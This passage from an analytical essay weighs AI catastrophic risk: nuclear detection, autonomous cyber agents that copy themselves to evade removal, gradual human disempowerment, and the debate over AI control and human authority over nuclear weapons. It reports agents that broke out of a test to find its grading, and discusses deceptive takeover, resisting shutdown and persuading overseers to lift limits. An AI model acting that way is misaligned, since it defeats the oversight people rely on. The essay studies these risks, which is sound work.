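AI could help find both. Software can study every satellite image of every road, which analysts cannot, and combine the images with radio signals and records of past movements. An attacker would have to track a mobile launcher continuously, because an old picture is of little use. If the launcher drives off at 50 kilometres an hour when an enemy missile takes off on a half-hour flight, it could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it started by the time the missile lands.

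Submarines are harder to find. Light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies search mainly by listening. AI may be able to pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea, but it cannot detect a submarine that leaves no measurable trace.

Better detection could quickly raise the chance that a rival finds all of a country's missile submarines. Suppose the country keeps four at sea and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the rival has about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. If its chance of finding each one rises to 90 per cent, its chance of finding all four rises to about 66 per cent. That figure would be higher still if one AI method worked against every submarine of the same design.

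The weaker country cannot inspect its rival's software, so it has to plan for the possibility that the software works. It might keep its missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side worries that the other will strike first out of fear, which gives it a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace.

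Fast autonomous strikes on command systems could create the same fear. A country that lost its radars and communications within minutes might still have all its missiles but no way to order their use. Leaders who feared this would be tempted to launch while an order could still get through. Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them in a conventional war might look like the start of a nuclear one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if a country expects a rival's AI to bring complete military dominance, it may also go to war before the rival can finish building it.

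Competitors' desire for reliable systems does not reduce the danger here, because a submarine detector is more threatening when it is reliable. A country would also struggle to convince its rival that it had given up the capability, since the rival could not confirm that every copy of the software was gone.

A better reply is that the country with the hidden weapons can adapt by using decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines, and AI may help with all of these. AI could also improve warning systems and give leaders more time to judge a doubtful signal. Maas and colleagues think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe than drone swarms do. This seems right given how destructive nuclear weapons are, but it is much less clear whether AI will help more with hiding weapons or with finding them.

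### Cyber weapons that escape their makers

A drone that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, therefore compare such an escape to an industrial accident. They worry more about AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human supervision, because software needs no supplies and can copy itself.

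States would have reason to aim autonomous cyber agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life gives them leverage over an enemy. Small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills their leaders or cuts them off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push governments into using these agents before anyone has fully tested them. When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one.

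An agent might spread to computers in many countries because its designers wanted it to survive, or because it found that copying itself helped with its mission. It could divide a large AI model into pieces that ran on different machines, with spare copies of each piece. If defenders cleaned one machine, the others could replace what it had held. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unstable connections would make this difficult, but they think well-funded states could probably solve that engineering problem within a few years. Even without a goal of its own, such an agent might go on attacking power stations after a ceasefire because it had never received the order to stop.

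Simpler programs have already spread beyond their intended targets. The American and British governments say that in 2017 the Russian military released the NotPetya worm against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from NotPetya and another worm of that year, WannaCry, at more than $14 billion, although both were tiny programs that could not adapt.

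Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might not notice an AI model moving between computers, despite its size, because several past breaches, including one at AT&T, involved hundreds of gigabytes of data and still escaped timely detection. They also doubt that an international ban would work, because a state cannot prove what cyber weapons it has without revealing the software flaws they exploit, which would make the weapons useless.

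A careful government would want a reliable way to switch its agent off. But an enemy could try to find and use the same switch, so the designers of a weapon meant for automatic retaliation might decide to leave it out.

Victims can recover even if the attacker cannot recall the weapon. The shipping company Maersk, hit badly by NotPetya, reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in about ten days. But Maersk still had electricity, and the worm did not adapt to the repairs. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls and paper records so that a waterworks, for example, could run without its network. They describe the danger as catastrophic but do not claim that it would end civilisation. The danger would be greater in a society that had removed its manual controls because the automatic ones had worked so well.

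### How people could gradually lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people's labour, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody votes or protests. AI could weaken both, and people could easily overlook the loss of the second because every society so far has depended on human labour.

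In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. The economy is therefore largely people making things for other people. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would have less income to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

The same reasoning applies to armed force. A government that depends on human soldiers and police cannot treat their families too badly, because the soldiers and police may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces that obeyed orders would remove these limits, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it grew.

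Governments also have reason to listen to their citizens because they need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated economy to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia, where citizens are fairly well off but cannot vote their rulers out, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

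Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it remains a stable one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and defend the country, so Norway is only a partial test.

People might remain rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They contrast it with an absolute form, in which people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe, because in a simplified economic model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

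Reliable systems would not prevent any of this. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets the lower costs it wanted, and the effect on the staff's political influence is not its concern. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the process as an accumulation of separate decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. Attempts to protect people can also create new problems. If a government supports everybody who has lost a job to AI, those people rely on it for their income, but it no longer needs their work or taxes.

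The result could resemble a takeover even though nobody planned one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares this drift with a single AI system weakening human authority as it pursues its goal, and argues that both can leave people with formal authority but no real power.

### How dependence could end in collapse

People might also lose influence gradually, until a crisis exposes how fragile society has become. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system's attack on humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over time, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

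Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. In it, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that its citizens no longer believe will struggle to organise the response to a power cut.

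The mechanism is plausible, since most large disasters have several causes. Showing that a severe collapse would be permanent is harder. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their jobs and institutions failing would probably strike, vote for different leaders or demand bans. But Jedlička does not expect a calm correction, because fear of AI could itself cause serious conflict, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

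*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes another way dependence on AI could end badly. In the first part of the essay, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure. For instance, a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without reducing crime. People gradually lose the ability to tell whether things are going well.

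In the second part, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence, and society comes to rely on them. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then creates conditions that some of these systems cannot handle. Their failure strains others, which fail too. By then people may be unable to run essential services themselves. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano stood by his description of the outcome: "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored".

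This part of the essay is partly about misaligned AI, because it includes systems that seek influence. But ordinary errors could also cause a correlated failure, where many systems fail at once because they share a model, data or a dependency. If ten banks use separate methods and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that all ten will fail is practically zero. If they all rely on the same AI model, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly, the chance is 1 per cent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly attributes humanity's resilience to the fact that its many parts fail for different reasons.

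Banks' desire for reliability can make this worse. If one model is clearly better than the rest, every bank has a good reason to choose it. Each bank is then less likely to fail in a normal year, but more likely to fail at the same time as the others.

### Whether people could take control back

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that a halfway state would not last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to repair the damage. If people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that this period might be short, and thought people would most likely solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe.

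In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave a reason to be pessimistic about reversing the handover. If people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other workforce to turn to. The AI employees would be doing almost everything in the world, would not want the change, and would be powerful enough to stop it.

That reply assumes that the AI systems would resist. If they did not, people could in principle switch them off, but more ordinary obstacles would remain. Few people might remember how to do the work. Owners would lose money, and the first country to give up automated factories or weapons would put itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressures to undermine laws that require human oversight or restrict what AI systems may own, because the more such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to get around them.

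Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may still have a realistic way to regain their influence. Modern societies cannot manage without electricity, but governments still regulate the companies that supply it. People could plausibly lose influence over an automated economy, but they could still recover it through politics if governments had to listen to them. Automated armies and police are more worrying, because whoever controlled them could refuse to give them up, and people would have no soldiers of their own to force a handover.

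## The case against treating this as an existential risk

People who reject the existential claim reject different parts of it. Some doubt that an AI system would ever gain enough control over weapons or money to threaten humanity. Others accept that it might, but expect people to survive and eventually take back control. Evidence for one view may be irrelevant to the other. For example, a bank's limits on what its software can spend make a takeover harder, but have no bearing on whether a country could recover from a war.

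*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most detailed argument that AI will not gain control of weapons or financial systems. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades but remained tools that people controlled. They present this as a worldview and as the outcome they consider most likely, and do not claim to have proved it.

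### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A chess program can beat any person, but it cannot move money or fire a missile unless somebody connects it to a bank account or a launcher.

The fear of losing control is that AI systems will become more capable and that this capability will give them more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can prevent it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they try to make sure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests.

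Engineers already commonly use many of the tools for limiting an AI system's power. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Fail-safes return a faulty system to a safe state, audits check for problems before and during use, and simple, reliable programs can supervise more capable ones. If a fund let an AI agent trade from an account holding $1 million, with separate software preventing it from borrowing or short selling, the agent could lose at most $1 million, even if it became ten times better at predicting prices.

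Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the arrangement in nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast reactions and people control the overall system. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a faster, less safe competitor.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress. It accepts that such controls would be useful while AI remains close to human ability, and could buy time to find something better. But it compares using them against a far more capable system to using ordinary web security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security, but they still check whether their employees work for the enemy.

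Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will face such an opponent, because people will have their own AI tools. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which AI persuades people to give money to charity, since people often do that willingly. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should peak at the human level. This disagreement matters because someone at the fund can raise the $1 million limit, and persuading that person might be easier than breaking the software.

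People might also hand over power without being persuaded to. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan's own predictions to mean that AI would make most decisions in place of an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. Capability and power would still be different in that world, but a more capable system would usually get more power.

Intelligence is distinct from power, so a sufficiently intelligent system would not automatically become powerful. A system could still be dangerous if its owners gave it broad powers or if it were capable enough to get around its limits.

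### How quickly institutions would hand over control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Even in factories, a safer setting, owners needed decades to benefit much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

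Careless companies can also suffer for their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, overtook more aggressive developers of self-driving cars. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, particularly AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites $800 million in contracts between the American defence department and four AI companies.

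These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, but not that they give it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment still writes the prescription. The figures are therefore better evidence that AI can influence decisions indirectly than that institutions are giving it formal control.

The argument for slow adoption is much weaker for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their own example suggests why the exclusion matters. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, which give them an advantage over rivals, but not nuclear power stations, where an accident mainly hurts the country that built the station. Armies also cannot test AI in small nuclear wars before relying on it in a large one, whereas a car company can test self-driving cars on quiet streets first.

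In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern but expected bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades. If he is right, banks and regulators will have time to correct mistakes. But slow adoption would not make the final arrangement safe. An army could spend twenty years carefully automating a task that it should have left to people.

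### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, and had underestimated how quickly it could improve at tasks such as hacking.

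These are substantial concessions. In 2025 they argued that a system would have to behave well in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before anyone had trusted the agents with such decisions.

They kept their main conclusion. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they warn that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

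They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This fits their expectation that problems will emerge gradually. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigators can only study the agents that somebody noticed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell drew a more worrying lesson in November 2026, when he said that similar events "could easily occur in financial markets" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The comparison is not exact, because markets have safeguards that OpenAI's test lacked, such as trading halts. The incidents did weaken the assumption that organisations will use ordinary safety engineering just because it is available, but they did less to weaken the claim that it works when used.

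### Gaps in the takeover story

Other arguments concern the goals AI systems would have. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans and other animals evolved to survive and compete, they argued, but engineers don't have to build such instincts into a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed in the *New York Times* that year that a machine could have superhuman intelligence without common sense. In her view, human intelligence is closely tied to common sense and values, and nobody has shown that its other parts could exist without them.

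Russell answers the point about instincts with an example of instrumental convergence. A robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without an instinct for survival. But this does not close the gap that Thorstad identified, since the robot might not resist being switched off strongly enough to threaten anybody.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would trust a dangerous robot with anything important. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more important work. This is a good answer to stories about a machine that takes its instructions too literally, but a poor one to Bostrom's story of a system that behaves well only until it can take over.

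Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, which people cannot normally do with a human liar, and they can use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. Whether this would work depends on how quickly detection methods improve compared with the systems' ability to deceive, which nobody knows for systems that do not exist yet.

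Other critics think the whole debate uses misleading metaphors. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a 2026 newsletter essay, finds two well-known scenarios unconvincing, one in which AI escapes and people probably become extinct or end up as something like pets, and another in which people slow AI down and end up with gods as servants. It argues that calling AI a god discards information people need to make sensible decisions about it. This is a fair criticism of how people discuss AI, but a misleading metaphor does not show that the event it describes is impossible.

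These objections defeat the claim that superhuman ability would lead more or less automatically to a takeover, but not Carlsmith's more cautious version, which already allows for doubt at each step.

### Should we blame the people who delegate?

An AI system can launch a nuclear missile only if a government has built the missile and somebody has given the system a way to influence its launch. On this view, the danger comes from the weapon and from the person who gives the system that influence, so the remedies are arms control and accountability, and talk of machines with intentions distracts from both. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the language people use about AI misdirects public concern and derails legal debate. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs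 Are Not Going Rogue*, also reject the word, but add that AI systems still pose risks.

Arms control has the advantage of working regardless of an AI system's goals. A country that does not keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes cannot launch them that quickly in response to a false warning, whether the warning comes from an AI system or a tired officer. Missiles are also easier to inspect than software. American and Soviet inspectors counted the other country's missiles under their treaties, but no inspector can determine a model's goals by reading its code.

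Accountability is less reliable for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and there might be no courts left after a large enough nuclear war. If a company worth $10 billion sells software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though this would prevent $100 billion of expected damage.

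Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, especially since society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks. A company that expects lawsuits over dangers it knew about has a reason not to look for them too carefully. Ramakrishnan wants governments or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks before any harm occurs.

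Blaming whoever was supervising the machine can also be unfair and ineffective. In January 2021 the automatic throttle on an Indonesian airliner, Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, malfunctioned. The pilots were not monitoring their engine instruments closely enough to notice for several minutes, and when the autopilot disengaged they could not recover from the dive that followed. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the threat of punishment does little to change this. An officer supervising an AI warning system would have the same difficulty, so accountability would need to extend to the people who designed the officer's job.

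This argument correctly identifies many of the best places to intervene, but it is about who should remove the danger, not how large the danger is. If a government foolishly let software control its nuclear weapons and a war resulted, blaming the government would not make the war any less destructive.

### Could AI make the world safer?

AI might also reduce the chance of a disaster involving weapons or financial systems. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for security flaws. If governments restricted such models, determined attackers might train their own while defenders went without.

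Some of the benefits predate today's chatbots. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described software that uses probability to interpret signals from the network that monitors for nuclear tests. It missed about 60 per cent fewer seismic events than the automatic system then in use. Better detection is useful for arms control, because countries are more willing to accept a ban on nuclear tests if they expect to detect cheating. In finance, the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year.

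AI could also improve nuclear warning by comparing data from many sensors faster than officers can. But better software could make people less careful. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms over some period, and officers believe 1 in 1,000 of them. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If a new AI system reduces the number of false alarms to 10, but officers trust it so much that they believe 1 in 50, the expected number of mistakes doubles to 0.2.

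If officers stayed as careful as before, the expected number of mistakes would fall to 0.01. The benefits therefore depend on how people use the system as well as on how accurate it is. In cybersecurity, too, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it plausible in their essay on the incidents that more capable agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they call for urgent work to help the defenders.

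This argument is a good reason to count the disasters AI might prevent along with those it might cause. It does not show that the total risk would fall. Catching more fraud every year would be valuable but would not compensate for even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war.

### Doubts that control would be fatal

Even if all the earlier arguments failed and AI systems gained control of important weapons or financial institutions, many sceptics would still expect humanity to recover. People live in too many places for most disasters to reach them all, and financial losses do not destroy the farms and factories people need. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to contribute to inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, but think these problems are unlikely to be existential. They want governments to prepare for shocks in general and to avoid concentrating power, so that one failure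 does not spread everywhere.

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of how much this doubt matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, about disasters before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2.13 per cent, and the chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive at 0.38 per cent. These medians imply that about one such catastrophe in six would end in extinction or very close to it. The medians for AI experts were 12 and 3 per cent, which imply about one in four.

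Both groups thus expected humanity to survive most catastrophes that AI might cause. But the tournament's extinction question does not cover permanent disempowerment, so doubts about extinction do not address that possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company could become so big and powerful that its failure might bring down civilisation, although they consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself.

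### Why sceptics distrust expert probabilities

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable" on television. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) complains that few journalists asked where such estimates came from, and that they assumed the people building AI must know best. It argues that the AI industry benefits from the belief that its products are almost too powerful to control. Commercial interest may explain some executives' warnings, but it is a weak explanation for those of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

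Surveys show that concern extends well beyond a few prominent researchers, but the numbers are unstable. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that any future AI advance would cause human extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group, asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, gave a median answer of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording and did not have a settled estimate. Only about 15 per cent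 of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

The estimates also differ widely between groups. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about an eighth of the AI experts' 3 per cent in the same tournament, and less than a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's figure, even though his covers only one decade. None of these estimates separates disasters involving weapons or financial systems from other kinds, so they cannot show how dangerous it would be to give AI control of either.

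Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game, but researchers estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the practice of multiplying these estimates by the value of humanity's future to decide on policy.

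"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. It compares this to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the question. The paper does not class nuclear war as speculative, because no measurement could rule it out.

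The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are not much better founded. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The project also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed warnings of a coronavirus pandemic because the warnings rested on unproven assumptions. It argues that being very unsure whether something is safe is not a reason to act as if it were safe.

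This reply does not answer the sceptics' criticism of the numbers, and the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is not a sound basis for policy. But it does show that a missing probability should not be treated as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is also less reassuring for weapons than it first appears, because although an AI takeover may be speculative in their sense, an AI error that made nuclear war more likely would add to a risk they accept is real.

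## How much control of weapons AI is being given

Armed forces are giving AI far more control over conventional weapons than over nuclear ones. Several nuclear powers say people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and none has announced plans to let AI make that decision. But armed forces are bringing AI into the earlier stages of the process, when officers collect and interpret evidence. In conventional war, AI already helps people choose targets and guide drones, and the United States wants to spend much more on autonomous systems.

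Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption excludes military AI. Once people connect a weapon to AI, a misaligned system would not have to seize it, and an ordinary error could do more damage through it.

### From the sensors to the launch order

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, while people interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Much of this automation may not be AI in the modern sense. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reserves the term "AI" for systems that learn from large sets of data, as opposed to software that follows rules a programmer wrote.

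Learning systems are in development. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could detect broken equipment from unusual sensor readings, which might have helped identify the faulty chip of June 1980.

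Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers must rely on tests and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system may therefore do well in simulation but struggle in real use. An enemy could also tamper with the system's training data so that it ignores certain threats, and operators might not notice until a crisis.

Even very accurate warning software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 harmless events a year, such as fires and satellite launches, and mistakes one in a million for an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, false alarms would be about 100 times as common as real ones, and an officer who knew nothing else should assume that an alarm was false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 10 a year, an alarm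 would be about as likely to be real as false. The officer therefore needs to understand the political situation as well as the sensor data, and Agahi doubts that AI systems can supply that understanding.

Assessment and advice follow detection. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* listed intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI spreading across the organisations responsible for nuclear weapons. The group, which works to reduce nuclear risks, calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality".

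Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in a 2026 interview that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they named was cybersecurity for command systems.

These accounts are compatible because an intelligence tool that the Pentagon bought for conventional war could shape a president's view of an enemy's intentions in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody had added AI to the nuclear command system. But much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's evidence comes from conventional conflicts, so it better supports a warning about where the technology is going than a claim about how much nuclear officers use it today.

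Governments have most clearly excluded AI from the decision to launch and the order that follows. There is no public evidence that any state lets an AI system make that decision.

### Promises about human control

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step.

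The promise is narrow, because a president who ordered a launch after reading a false AI assessment would still have kept it. Britain and France go further. Their stated policy is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the commitment to the people who prepare the evidence, though it does not rule out their using AI. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment for the United States.

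India's representative, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

American law contains a weaker version of the same principle. In a defence act of December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. As a statement of policy, the provision sets no penalty and does not specify which actions people must perform.

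On 10 June 2026, a Senate committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would go further. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. It has no legal force until both chambers agree on a final text and the president signs it.

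None of these promises comes with inspections, so a rival planning for the worst would not rely on them. But they do give officials in each country a reason to object if someone proposes a more automatic system.

### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, shows that a state can automate much of a nuclear launch without modern AI. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 to make sure the country could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders.

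The journalist David Hoffman described how the system worked in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, drawing partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and it would test whether it could still communicate with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

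Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the government did not adopt it. The officers' role was still small. In the bunker, they would have had little information beyond what the system gave them, and their instructions were written for a situation in which their commanders were dead.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Leaders who trusted it would not have to launch at the first warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed. This is a serious argument, since haste is one of the main dangers in nuclear decision-making. But a fault in Perimeter could have been disastrous in the kind of crisis that would lead someone to switch it on. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter enemies who did not know it existed.

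The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational. Outsiders do not know how much Russia has changed it since, or whether it now uses machine learning.

Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In November 2025, American diplomats complained that Russia had tested it while a UN disarmament committee was meeting, according to the unofficial transcript of *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). A person would presumably order its launch, but it would then have to steer itself for a long time in deep water, where radio contact is difficult. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight is much shorter.

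### The UN vote on nuclear AI

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

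The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

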